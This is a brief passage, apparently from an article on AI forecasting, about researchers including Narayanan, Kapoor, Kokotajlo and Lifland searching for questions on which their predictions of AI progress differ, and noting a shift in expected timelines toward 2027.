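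It has been difficult to find a question on which the forecasts differ that much. Before the joint statement, Kapoor, Larsen, Carlini and others spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The five authors said in November 2025 that they were working on shared measures to tell their two futures apart. Now that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, such a measure should be easier to find, unless Narayanan and Kapoor have moved their forecasts just as far.
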